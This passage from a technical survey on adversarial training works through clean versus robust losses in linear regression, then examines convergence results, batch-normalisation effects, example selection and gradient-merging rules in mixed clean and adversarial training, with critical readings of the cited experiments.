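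The equilibrium problem here has loss ½w². Relative to its gradient, the bias is 0.01 when w is positive and −0.03 when w is negative, however close w is to zero. Bounding only the bias's length would leave a floor of 0.0009 on the squared gradient. But the bias pushes w towards zero on both sides, so Demidovich and colleagues' condition holds with q = 1 and u = 0, and their theorem leaves no floor as the steps get smaller.

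## Working the analysis through in linear regression

We can calculate every quantity in the analysis exactly for linear regression with a single weight. Let the input x and the label noise z be independent standard normal variables, and let y = x + z. The model predicts wx, the loss is ½(y − wx)², and the attacker may move x by at most ε = 0.1. The label y is now a real number, and the attack doesn't change it.

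### The clean and robust losses

The residual e = y − wx equals (1 − w)x + z. It is normal with mean zero and variance s² = 1 + (1 − w)², so the clean loss is

R(w) = ½s² = ½ + ½(1 − w)²,

with its minimum at w = 1.

Moving the input by δ changes the residual to e − wδ. The attacker wants this to be as far from zero as possible and therefore moves x by ε against the sign of we. The size of the residual grows from |e| to |e| + ε|w|. Since E|e| = √(2/π)·s, squaring, halving and averaging give

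R_adv(w) = ½s² + √(2/π)·ε|w|s + ½ε²w².

The constant √(2/π), about 0.798, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

The two perturbations ±ε tie only if w = 0 or e = 0, and e = 0 has probability zero. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient that training computes is therefore the gradient of R_adv. For positive w it is

R_adv′(w) = (w − 1) + √(2/π)·ε( s + w(w − 1)/s ) + ε²w.

At the clean optimum w = 1, the clean gradient is zero and the adversarial gradient is √(2/π)·ε + ε² = 0.0798 + 0.01, or about 0.090. This adversarial gradient is positive, so gradient descent lowers the weight.

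The Lipschitz bound L_θx·ε doesn't help here because the derivative of the parameter gradient with respect to x, 2wx − y, is unbounded. We can still bound the change for each example. At w = 1, the attack changes an example's gradient by ε·sign(z)(z − x) + ε², and the size of this change averages at most 0.123. The true gap is smaller because the term −ε·sign(z)x has a random sign and averages to zero.

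### How far the minimum moves

Let G′(w) be the gap R_adv′(w) − R′(w). The mixed loss has gradient (w − 1) + αG′(w), so its minimiser satisfies w = 1 − αG′(w). Solving this numerically gives the values in the table.

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser of R_α | 1 | 0.957 | 0.917 |
| Excess clean loss | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0035 |
| Limit on the excess from the bias bound | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0040 |
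| Robust loss | 0.5848 | 0.5819 | 0.5811 |

The first-order formula for small budgets predicts a displacement of 0.0798α, which would put the minimisers at 0.960 and 0.920, close to the exact values.

We bound the bias on the interval from w = 0.9 to w = 1. The clean loss satisfies the PL condition with λ = 1, because R′(w)² = (w − 1)² is exactly twice the excess loss. G′ rises from 0.082 at w = 0.9 to 0.0898 at w = 1, so the bias of a mixed batch is at most 0.0898α. The biased-gradient theorem then gives a floor of (0.0898α)²/2 on the excess clean loss, which is 0.0010 for α = 0.5 and 0.0040 for α = 1. Runs with exact gradients and small steps that start in the interval stay there, because the gradient of R_α is negative at 0.9 and positive at 1 for both values of α.

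The bound is nearly tight because the bias has nearly the same size and direction throughout the interval, and a constant bias is the theorem's worst case.

The last row shows how much robust loss falls in exchange for the extra clean loss. Half-and-half training achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction in robust loss with about a quarter of the full increase in clean loss.

### Retraining on frozen data

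Suppose that we attack the data once, against the model w = 1, and then fit a new weight to the result. The residuals at w = 1 are just the noise z, so the attacked input is x′ = x − ε·sign(z). Least squares on these data gives

w = E[yx′] / E[x′²] = (1 − √(2/π)·ε) / (1 + ε²) = 0.9202 / 1.01 = 0.911.

This overshoots the robust minimiser, 0.917. The loss on the frozen data has the same slope as R_adv at w = 1 but curves less (its second derivative is 1.01, versus 1.09), so its minimum is further away.

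Attacking the model w = 0.911 and refitting gives 0.9172, and a third round gives 0.9168. Each round reverses the sign of the error and reduces it to about a fourteenth of its previous size. The limit is an equilibrium point, and it minimises R_adv because the attack is exact.

Retraining settles quickly because the training distribution changes little when the model changes. If w changes to another positive value w′, the attack reverses only on examples whose residual changes sign. These make up at most |w − w′|/π of the data, and each of their attacked inputs moves by 2ε. The training distribution therefore shifts by at most (2ε/π)|w − w′|, or 0.064|w − w′|, in W_1.

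### Removing the label noise

Now let y = x, so that w = 1 fits every example perfectly. The residual is (1 − w)x, so all the residuals change sign together as w rises past 1. The attack then switches from moving every input towards zero to moving every input away from zero. At w = 1, the slope of the robust loss jumps from −√(2/π)·ε + ε² to √(2/π)·ε + ε², or from −0.070 to 0.090 when ε = 0.1.

R_adv is convex, so w = 1 remains its minimiser as long as the slope on the left is not positive. This holds for every ε up to √(2/π), or about 0.80. Since the clean slope at w = 1 is zero, the same threshold applies to the mixed loss for any α above zero. Beyond the threshold, the minimiser of R_adv is

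w = (1 − √(2/π)·ε) / (1 − 2√(2/π)·ε + ε²),

which falls to 0.5 at ε = 1 and reaches zero at ε = √(π/2), or about 1.25.

With ε = 0.1 and α = 1, the bias near w = 1 is as large as 0.090, so a bound based on its size allows an excess clean loss of about 0.0040. The actual excess is zero because the bias pushes w back towards 1 from both sides. A bound on the bias therefore gives only an upper limit on how far the minimum moves.

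Any amount of noise removes this protection. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the slope of R_adv at w = 1 is √(2/π)·εσ + ε², which is positive for every budget. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the robust minimiser is 0.990.

### From one weight to many

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive the same robust loss for any number of inputs. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, the true weights are θ₀, and the attack is limited in Euclidean norm. In the formula for R_adv, ‖θ‖ replaces |w| and ‖θ − θ₀‖² replaces (1 − w)². The loss depends only on these two lengths, so its minimiser is θ₀ scaled down. If θ₀ has length 1 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the shrinkage factors are again 0.957 and 0.917 in any dimension.

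Both losses are convex, so raising α from 0 to 1 traces the best possible trade-off between them. No linear model can do better on both losses than a point on this curve, however much data it is trained on.

With limited data, adversarial training can also lower the clean loss. Javanmard and colleagues let the numbers of examples and weights grow in a fixed ratio. Adversarial training lowered the clean loss when there were fewer examples than weights and raised it when there was plenty of data. The worked example cannot show the improvement because it uses the exact population loss.

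The inputs may also have unequal variances. Let Σ be their covariance matrix. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, measure the error against the noiseless prediction θ₀·x and show that θ₀ remains the robust optimum up to

ε = √(2/π)·‖θ₀‖ / √(θ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹θ₀).

If all the variances are 1, the threshold is again 0.80. If half of the squared length of θ₀ lies in a direction with variance 1 and half in a direction with variance 0.01, the threshold falls to 0.11, because small inputs with large weights are easy to attack.

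Above the threshold, the optimum is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ₀ for some positive λ. This is the solution of ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the weights. It shrinks the weights most in low-variance directions. Above a second, higher threshold, the optimum is zero. Xing and colleagues remark that the loss against noisy labels has similar properties, but the lower threshold is an exception, as the slope at w = 1 showed.

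Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, extend the formula to attacks in any norm:

2R_adv = A² + ε²B² + 2√(2/π)·εAB,

where A is the root-mean-square error on clean inputs, again without label noise, and B = ‖θ‖_* is the dual norm of the weights. (They call this function of θ non-convex, but it is an average of maxima of convex functions and therefore convex.)

Scetbon and Dohmatob also ask whether ordinary training can find a robust model if it stops early. Gradient descent on the clean loss starts from zero and gradually approaches θ₀. Against a Euclidean attack, some point on the way has a robust loss within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum. No such bound exists for attacks whose budget is an ellipsoid. In a two-input example, they make the budget ever longer in one direction and shorter in the other, and the robust loss at even the best stopping point becomes arbitrarily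 large relative to the optimum. The inputs have equal variances, so stopping early shrinks both weights in the same proportion, although only one of them is easy to attack.

These formulas assume normal inputs and squared loss. For other distributions, the constant √(2/π) would change, and the mean absolute residual might no longer be a fixed multiple of the residual's standard deviation.

### Stochastic gradient descent in high dimensions

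The minimiser is where training should end up, but it doesn't show how stochastic gradient descent gets there. In July 2026 Sabelli described this path exactly for normal inputs in d dimensions, a Euclidean budget and an exactly solved attack. Each step uses one fresh example and a learning rate proportional to 1/d. As d grows, the randomness averages out, and the robust loss after td steps follows a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. The framework also covers logistic regression and data from two normal clusters.

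For least squares, the gradient of the robust loss is

∇R_adv = (1 + √(2/π)·εq)(∇R + λ_eff θ), with λ_eff = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε/q) / (1 + √(2/π)·εq).

Here q is ‖θ‖/√(2R), the length of the weight vector relative to the root-mean-square residual. Adversarial training thus behaves like clean training with a higher learning rate and a ridge penalty, both of which depend on q. The penalty is strong when the residuals are large compared with the weights. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises.

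At the robust minimiser of the one-weight example, q is 0.914. The learning rate is then 7% higher than in clean training, and the penalty is 0.0907. Ridge regression with this penalty gives w = 1/(1 + 0.0907) = 0.917, which matches the robust minimiser.

Clean least squares without label noise moves steadily towards its optimum at any constant learning rate below a fixed limit. Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for adversarial training. The attacked residuals are not zero at the optimum, so the gradients of single examples remain noisy there. As the weights approach the optimum, the largest learning rate that still brings them closer on average falls to zero.

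With a constant learning rate, some clean loss remains even when there is no label noise and the budget is below the 0.80 threshold. If q converges, the weights converge to a ridge solution, which approaches the minimiser that Xing and colleagues found as the learning rate goes to zero. The convergence of q is an assumption supported by simulations. The theory excludes θ = 0 and a perfect fit, where the gradient jumps. It also does not cover overfitting, because every example is fresh.

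Sabelli also derives two ideal learning rate schedules. One brings the weights as close as possible to the optimum at each step, and the other lowers the robust loss as much as possible. They can differ greatly when the input variances are very unequal. Both require knowing the data distribution and the true weights, so they are benchmarks for practical schedules.

### When the examples share a budget

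In September 2026, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, proved an exact formula for the attacker who can choose any distribution in a W_p ball around the sample. For squared loss and p between 2 and ∞, the worst average squared error is

max of (1/n) Σ ( |y_i − θ·x_i| + t_i‖θ‖_* )², over t_i ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σ t_i^p ≤ ε^p.

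Here t_i is the distance that example i may move. Staib and Jegelka's version of this reduction had a small error for finite samples, but for squared loss the reduction is exact. At p = ∞, every t_i equals ε and the problem becomes adversarial training. For p below 2, the worst-case loss is infinite because the squared error grows faster than the p-th power of the distance a point moves.

At p = 2, the attacker does best by making t_i proportional to the residual, and the formula becomes

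( root-mean-square residual + ε‖θ‖_* )².

With a maximum-norm budget, minimising this is the square-root Lasso, a method that favours models with few non-zero weights.

In the one-weight example, the shared budget raises the worst loss at w = 1 from 0.585 to ½(1.1)² = 0.605 and moves the minimiser from 0.917 to 0.899. The p = 2 loss has the form (A + εB)². When the residuals are normal, the robust loss has the form A² + ε²B² + 2√(2/π)·εAB, and Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the p = 2 loss exceeds it by at most 11.24%. They use the p = 2 loss as a simpler substitute for the robust loss.

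Stefansson and colleagues then show that the prediction error on the training inputs, relative to the true model, falls at least as fast as 1/√n. With a maximum-norm budget, it falls at least as fast as 1/n if few true weights are non-zero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. One can choose a budget that gives these guarantees without knowing the noise level, whereas ordinary Lasso regression requires knowing it.

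However, the budget must shrink in proportion to √(log d / n), so it serves to prevent overfitting rather than to represent a fixed threat. If ε stays at 0.1, more data will bring the fitted weight in the example closer to 0.917 instead of the true value of 1.

The paper also gives the exact budget at which predicting zero becomes optimal. For the population in the worked example at p = ∞, the condition is ε ≥ E[xy]/E|y| = 0.886. Without label noise the threshold is 1.25, so noise makes predicting zero optimal at a smaller budget.

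When the budget is very small and there are more weights than examples, the optimum fits the training data perfectly with the smallest possible dual norm. The results cover only squared loss, and the upper bounds on the error do not show which p is best. In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, the errors fell at the predicted rates for every p.

### Faster convergence on separable data

In classification, the clean and robust losses need not conflict. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the training examples, and let m be the largest distance that a separating classifier's decision boundary can keep from all of them. If the attack's Euclidean budget is below m, the attacked examples remain separable. Both losses then approach zero as the weights grow without limit in a suitable direction, and neither has a finite minimiser.

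*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies full-batch gradient descent on the exponential loss exp(−yθ·x). Clean and adversarial training both turn θ towards the direction with the largest margin m, but adversarial training can be faster. After T steps, the error in θ's direction is of order 1/log T for clean training and 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, for adversarial training with a budget just below m.

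The attack turns the loss on each example into exp(−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖), which reduces the effective margin to m − ε. The loss and its gradient therefore stay large until ‖θ‖ is much larger than in clean training. The part of θ that points away from the best direction stays bounded, so the error in θ's direction shrinks as θ grows. The adversarial gradient is biased relative to the clean loss, but following it reduces the clean loss on the training data faster than following the exact gradient does, roughly like exp(−√T) instead of 1/T.

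The speed-up requires knowing m, because the budget ε must be set from the number of steps T so that m − ε shrinks like √(log T / T). With a fixed budget, the guaranteed length of θ grows only like log T/(m − ε), so the guarantee improves by at most a constant factor. For other norms, Li and colleagues prove only a logarithmic rate. If the budget exceeds m, the robust loss has a finite minimiser, as in regression.

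They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten twos from nines. Adversarial training lowered the clean training loss faster than clean training did, most clearly for narrow networks. The theory does not cover these networks, and the result concerns training data only.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, by Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, presents a related model for linear classifiers when the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. It shows that a classifier can defend some directions in the data without losing accuracy.

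### Large steps

The analysis by Li and colleagues requires small step sizes, and with a maximum-norm budget they must be exponentially small in high dimensions. In November 2026, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* removed this restriction for logistic regression with a maximum-norm budget. If the attacked data remain separable, full-batch gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack.

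The distance from this direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, and a dataset of two points shows that no faster rate holds in general. This is extremely slow, since the expression only falls from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion.

On any one dataset, the robust loss falls at a rate of roughly 1/t, but no such rate holds across all datasets. For every sufficiently large number of steps T, *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* constructs a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps exceeds a positive constant that depends only on the budget. This holds for every constant step size. If training continues, the loss also rises infinitely often. In clean logistic regression, by contrast, the loss eventually falls at every step, and a large step size chosen for T can speed up convergence from 1/T to about 1/T².

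The dataset is a single example with one large feature and a huge number of small ones. The attack budget exceeds each small feature, so the ideal weight on each of them is zero. Each gradient step overshoots zero, so the weight changes sign and the attack reverses, as in the one-parameter classifier. Each of these weights adds only a little to the loss, but together they add more than progress on the large feature removes.

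The construction needs about 16T⁴ small features, or 16 trillion for T = 1,000. It rules out a guarantee for all separable datasets but does not show that practical problems behave this way. The results also cover only full-batch training, without the noise of random batches.

The paper then turns to neural networks and measures sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. In clean full-batch training with step size η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and hovers there. In adversarial training of four types of network on CIFAR-10, it rose at first and then drifted down. Liu and colleagues had found sharper minima at larger budgets, but they trained with random batches, so the two findings need not conflict. When small random perturbations replaced the attack, sharpness behaved as in clean training, so changing the data at every step does not by itself explain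 the decline.

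## Setting up and checking mixed training

In the linear examples, ε and α completely determined the mixed loss. In a deep network, the loss also depends on how clean and attacked examples pass through the network, which examples are attacked, how the two gradients are merged and when the mixture changes.

### One batch or two passes

Many image classifiers use batch normalisation layers. During training, such a layer takes each channel of activations, subtracts the batch mean m, divides by the batch standard deviation √v, and applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it replaces m and v with running averages from training.

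Suppose attacked examples make up a fraction s of a batch. In one channel, let the clean activations have mean m_c and variance v_c, and the attacked ones m_a and v_a. The layer then uses

m = (1 − s)m_c + s·m_a,

v = (1 − s)v_c + s·v_a + s(1 − s)(m_c − m_a)².

For example, suppose the clean activations have mean 0 and variance 1, the attacked ones have mean 1 and variance 2, and s = ½. Then m = 0.5 and v = 1.75. Normalization leaves a clean activation of 1 unchanged in a clean batch but reduces it to 0.38 in the mixed one.

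The loss on a clean image therefore depends on the attacked images around it. So does its gradient, because backpropagation runs through m and v as well. The batch gradient is no longer (1 − α)c + αa, with c and a computed on clean and attacked data alone. For a large batch and an exact attack, the population loss is

(1 − α) R(θ; s) + α R_adv(θ; s),

where both losses use the pooled statistics for the fraction s. If one raises α by putting more attacked images in each batch, the two functions change along with their weights. The fraction s can also differ from α. In the batches of Kurakin and colleagues, s was 0.5 and α about 0.23.

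Running the clean and attacked examples in separate passes restores the weighted sum, because each pass uses only its own statistics. But if both passes update the same running averages, the network in the example uses a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5 at test time, values that neither pass used.

| Arrangement | Population loss | Network at test time |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed batch | (1 − α)R(θ; s) + αR_adv(θ; s) | Matches training, if batches are large |
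| Two passes, shared layers | (1 − α)R(θ; 0) + αR_adv(θ; 1) | Uses averages that neither pass used |
| Two passes, separate layers | The same sum, but over two different networks | One of the two, which somebody has to choose |
| No batch normalisation | R_α(θ) | The network that training optimised |

*Mitigating Adversarial Training Instability with Batch Normalization* (Sridhar, Sitawarin and Wagner, 2021) measured how much this matters by training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 16/255, twice the usual perturbation budget.

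| Training loss | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_adv | No | 55.84 | 29.77 | 21.33 |
| R_adv | Yes | 66.44 | 34.03 | 24.26 |
| R + R_adv | No | 81.07 | 24.41 | 16.47 |
| R + R_adv | Yes | 51.34 | 23.69 | 12.46 |

Batch normalisation helped purely adversarial training, which Sridhar and colleagues attribute to a smoother loss and steadier inputs to the deeper layers. In mixed training it lowered clean accuracy by 30 points. With fixed loss functions and exact minimisers, the clean loss at α = ½ can't exceed the clean loss at α = 1. The networks without normalisation fit this order, with clean accuracy of 81.07% at α = ½ and 55.84% at α = 1, but with normalisation, accuracy was 15 points lower at α = ½ than at α = 1. Accuracy isn't the same as loss, and the runs may not have reached a minimum, but a reversal this large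 suggests that the normalised network was not minimising R_½.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give more direct evidence that the statistics differ. In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, they trained one network on clean ImageNet images and another on attacked ones, then plotted the running mean and variance of every channel in one layer. The two sets of points were clearly separated. However, the networks also have different weights, which could account for part of the difference. Sending both kinds of image through one network would isolate the effect of the attack.

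The first well-known remedy was to give clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version called AdvProp, which adds an auxiliary set of these layers and uses it to generate the attacks. The clean batch goes through the main set and the attacked batch through the auxiliary set, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. The other weights are shared, and the auxiliary layers are discarded after training. With budgets of at most 4/255, AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, by 7 points. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ImageNet.

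Write ψ_c and ψ_a for the two sets of layers. AdvProp then minimises

R(θ, ψ_c) + R_adv(θ, ψ_a).

The first term is computed on the network that people will use, and the second on a different network that shares most of its weights. No term therefore measures the robustness of the network in use. This suits Xie and colleagues, who wanted clean accuracy and used the attack to prevent overfitting.

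Anyone who wants robustness has to decide which batch normalisation layers to use for a test image without knowing whether someone has attacked it. Wang and colleagues point out that using the clean layers lowers robustness, while using the adversarial layers lowers clean accuracy. They removed batch normalisation and used a residual network that standardises its weights instead of its activations. With α = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, a 50-layer version correctly classified 74.06% of ImageNet images when they were clean and 23.56% under PGD. Adversarial training with batch normalisation gave 59.28% and 13.57%, and ordinary clean training gave about 76% on clean images.

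In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (September 2026), Hou and Liu extended the idea of separate layers to a continuous range of budgets by adding a small network that takes the budget ε as input and outputs a scale and a shift for each channel. The user must still choose ε at test time. With ε set to 0, their ResNet-18 classified 93.85% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 11.68% under PGD at 8/255. With ε set to 8/255, the figures were 87.44% and 45.16%.

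Xue and colleagues instead switched off the running averages. Without them, a network normalises each test batch by that batch's own statistics, so its prediction for one image can depend on the other images in the batch, which makes robustness harder to measure. Sridhar and colleagues had proposed normalising both versions with the statistics of just one, so that training and testing would match, but had not yet tried it.

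Clean training can also influence adversarial training through the labels. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) reviews methods that train on attacked images, using a clean-trained model's predictions as labels. These methods don't need a clean batch, so the statistics of clean and attacked images don't mix. But they no longer minimize R_adv or R_α, since both use the original labels.

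### The share of adversarial examples

If R_α is the target, α states how much robustness is worth compared with clean performance, and no experiment can settle that. Experiments can show what a given α costs. The experiments of Hou and Liu are informative here, although they mix five budgets and not two kinds of example. In training, they draw ε = 0 with probability

p = M/(M + 4)

and otherwise pick 1, 2, 4 or 8/255 with equal chance. Raising M from 1 to 4 therefore lowers the adversarial share from 0.8 to 0.5. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with PGD as the attack and WRN standing for the larger WideResNet-28-10.

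| M | Probability of a clean example | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, 8/255 | WRN, clean | WRN, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 92.08 | 43.45 | 94.19 | 48.27 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 92.77 | 44.85 | 94.56 | 46.63 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93.85 | 45.16 | 94.35 | 45.36 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 93.62 | 44.23 | 94.91 | 43.71 |

Doubling the clean weight from M = 1 to M = 2 raised both clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18. For the larger network, the same change lowered robust accuracy by 1.64 points. By M = 4, the larger network had lost 4.56 points of robust accuracy and gained 0.72 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 gained 4.19 points of clean accuracy between M = 1 and M = 4, while its robust accuracy at 8/255 stayed within 0.6 points.

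The larger network matches the theory of exact minimisers, and the smaller one doesn't. I would not conclude much from this difference, because the table has no error bars, and with 10,000 test images the standard error of the difference between two models can be as high as 0.7 points from sampling alone. The scale and shift also depend on ε, so the clean and robust losses are computed on partly different networks and need not trade off as they would in an ordinary network.

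Another problem is that PGD and AutoAttack can rank models differently. At 8/255, the ResNet-18 with M = 3 had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under PGD (45.16% against 43.10%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (25.28% against 31.29%). For the larger network, AutoAttack accuracy was 24.47% with M = 3 and 37.51% with ordinary adversarial training. A difference of a point or two in PGD accuracy in an ablation therefore doesn't establish which share gives the more robust model.

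Hou and Liu also trained an ordinary ResNet-18, without the extra network, on uniformly drawn budgets. As expected, this raised clean accuracy from 84.07% to 87.59% and lowered PGD accuracy at 8/255 from 43.10% to 39.21%, compared with training at 8/255 throughout. A model trained at 4/255 throughout was less robust (36.57%) and slightly more accurate on clean images (88.51%), even though the average budget in the mixed training was at most 4/255. The second-order term in the formula for the gap can explain this difference, because it grows with the average of ε² and so gives large budgets extra weight, whereas the first-order formula depends only on the average budget.

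### Which examples to attack

Attacking only part of each batch saves computation. If the attacked examples are chosen at random, the population loss is still R_α. The attacked fraction needn't equal α, because the adversarial loss is an average over the attacked examples and its weight is set separately.

In December 2025, Ye and colleagues proposed choosing which examples to attack by their margin, the network's output for the right class minus its highest output for any other. The chance of selection is proportional to 1/|margin|, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If four images have margins of 0.1, 1, 5 and −5, a single draw picks the first 88% of the time, the second 9%, and each of the others 2%. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the scheme rarely attacks images that the network gets right or wrong by a large margin.

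Let w_θ(x, y) be an example's chance of selection divided by the average chance. The population loss is then

(1 − α) R(θ) + α E_D[ w_θ(x, y) ℓ(θ; A_θ(x, y), y) ].

The clean term still averages over D, but the adversarial term averages over a version of D with extra weight near the decision boundary. Since w_θ changes with the model but the update treats it as fixed, the expected update may not be the gradient of this expression either. Importance weights have the same problem. Dividing each selected loss by w_θ would restore R_α, but it would make the gradients noisy whenever the scheme selects an unlikely example.

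On CIFAR-10, margin selection with a quarter of each batch attacked gave 79.32% clean accuracy and 40.25% accuracy under PGD, compared with 78.73% and 38.02% when every image was attacked. A second rule, which favours images whose clean gradients align with the batch gradient, gave 73.48% and 32.19%. Training took 199 minutes with partial attacks and 256 with full ones. That is 22% less time, though Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly a twofold reduction.

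These results warrant caution. A network trained only on clean images kept 11.55% accuracy under attack, whereas Hou and Liu's clean ResNet-18 kept 0.00% at the same budget, so the attack may have been weak. The paper names AutoAttack as a test but gives no results for it. Random selection also reached only 71.28% clean accuracy, 7 points below full adversarial training. This again reverses the expected order, since the loss for random selection includes a clean term. One possible cause is that batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 normally uses, mixed the statistics of clean and adversarial images.

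Selection can also change α, the adversarial share of the training examples. In *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023) attack every image, pool the clean and attacked versions, and train on the half of the pool with the highest loss, so α varies during training instead of being set in advance. In their CIFAR-10 run, most of the selected examples were adversarial at first, but after a few epochs most were clean. They suggest that the model learns the adversarial problem first and then improves its clean accuracy.

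Selection by loss should not produce that result. If the attack never lowers the loss, then whenever a clean image is above the cut-off, its attacked version is too, so at least half the selected examples must be adversarial. The printed formula for the score may explain the discrepancy. It subtracts the entries of the label vector, which always sum to 1, whereas cross-entropy would subtract the output for the correct class. This score does not depend on whether the prediction is right. It ranks images by the size of the network's outputs, which may well be larger for clean images. If the code follows the formula, the drift reflects the network's confidence and is weak evidence about the order in which it learns.

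The method saved about 2% of the training time, because it selects after the attack, and the attack is the expensive part.

### Merging the two gradients

One can also compute c and a separately and combine them by a rule that looks at both. The conflict-aware rule of Xue and colleagues works from the cosine φ between c and a and a threshold γ, usually 0.8 or 0.9. If φ is above γ, the update uses c alone. Otherwise it uses

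g = a + κc, with κ = ‖a‖( γ√(1 − φ²) − φ√(1 − γ²) ) / ( ‖c‖√(1 − γ²) ).

The rule keeps the part of a perpendicular to c and replaces the part along c with a multiple of c, chosen so that the cosine between g and c is exactly γ. The length of g is then ‖a‖√(1 − φ²)/√(1 − γ²). The table uses γ = 0.8 and gradients of length 1. The adversarial share is the weight on a divided by the sum of the weights on a and c.

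| Cosine between c and a | Weight κ on c | Adversarial share | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.44 |
| Just below 0.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 1 |
| Just above 0.8 | Clean gradient only | 0 | 1 |

The share jumps from 1 to 0 as the cosine passes the threshold. The zero update in the first row is more surprising, because Xue and colleagues designed the rule to keep training from stopping when a = −c. The update is still zero in that case, and it is zero whenever a and c point in exactly opposite directions, whatever their lengths. The gradients oppose each other at minimisers of the mixed loss, so the rule could stop at the minimiser for any α strictly between 0 and 1, and where it stops would depend on the path training takes.

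There may be no fixed loss whose gradient is g. The matrix of derivatives of a gradient is symmetric. When a and c are themselves gradients, the derivative of a + κ(θ)c is symmetric only if the term c(∇κ)ᵀ is symmetric, which requires ∇κ to be zero or parallel to c. The rule does not ensure this. One can still choose a target and treat g as a biased estimate of its gradient, but the convergence theorems require a bound on that bias, which the rule does not provide.

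Batch noise adds a separate bias. With a fixed α, the update averaged over batches equals the population gradient. Here φ is computed from each batch and the rule is nonlinear, so the average update differs from the rule applied to the average gradients. The clean and attacked batches contain the same images, so their gradients share much of their noise, which makes them look more alike than they are. Suppose c and a have length 1 and point in exactly opposite directions, and each batch adds the same perpendicular noise of squared length 10 to both. The measured cosine is then (10 − 1)/(10 + 1) = 0.82, so with γ = 0.8 the rule would discard the adversarial gradient.

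Every update also has a positive inner product with the batch's clean gradient, so a small enough step always lowers the clean loss on that batch. But the step can raise the adversarial loss, and with γ = 0.8 it does so whenever the cosine is between −1 and −0.6.

The results fit a rule that favours the clean loss. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.59% to 90.09% and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.17% to 24.72%. The tables of Xue and colleagues include no AutoAttack figure for a fixed mixture, so these numbers alone don't show whether the rule improves the trade-off or only moves along the same curve. As a rough comparison, ordinary adversarial training in the experiments of Hou and Liu reached 84.07% clean accuracy and 31.29% under AutoAttack. Both are lower than the rule's results with γ = 0.8, but the training settings differ.

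The PGD results look much better, but they are suspicious. Accuracy fell only from 74.42% at ε = 8/255 to 70.33% at 32/255, a budget large enough to change an image visibly. A working attack should reduce accuracy far more when its budget is quadrupled. The fixed mixture's accuracy also fell too little, from 47.03% to 38.77%. The paper lists the fixed mixture's clean accuracy as 82.39% in one table and 76.27% in another, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. In figures for Swin and ViT, two pretrained image models, the rule gave better combinations of clean and robust accuracy after fine-tuning. For CIFAR-100, Xue and colleagues plot both methods under several attacks, including AutoAttack, and report a smaller advantage for the rule than on CIFAR-10.

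### Finishing on clean data

A schedule changes the target partway through training. If training begins on R_adv and ends on R, the final target is R, and the first phase affects the result only through the parameters it passes to the second. In the one-weight regression, the first phase has no lasting effect. Adversarial training moves w to 0.917, then the clean phase returns it to 1 and the robust loss to 0.5848, the same values that clean training alone gives. A deep network has many minima, so its first phase can have a lasting effect.

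Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet models on ImageNet with 175 epochs of adversarial training followed by clean training. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.8% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 84.5% from clean training alone. The smaller EfficientNet-B3 reached 81.5%, compared with 81.7% for clean training alone and 78.2% for adversarial training throughout.

More evidence comes from ordinary data augmentation. In *Data Augmentation Revisited*, He, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained networks with strong augmentation for 400 epochs and then with only crops and flips for 50 epochs. With Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, CIFAR-100 accuracy rose from 78.95% to 80.85%, and the loss on clean training images fell from 0.098 to 0.0024. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network gained at most 0.4 points. Weakening the augmentation gradually worked about as well as stopping it at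 once. He, Xie and colleagues attribute the gain to removing a distribution gap. In their account, augmentation leads the network to a good region, and clean data then bring it closer to the minimum there.

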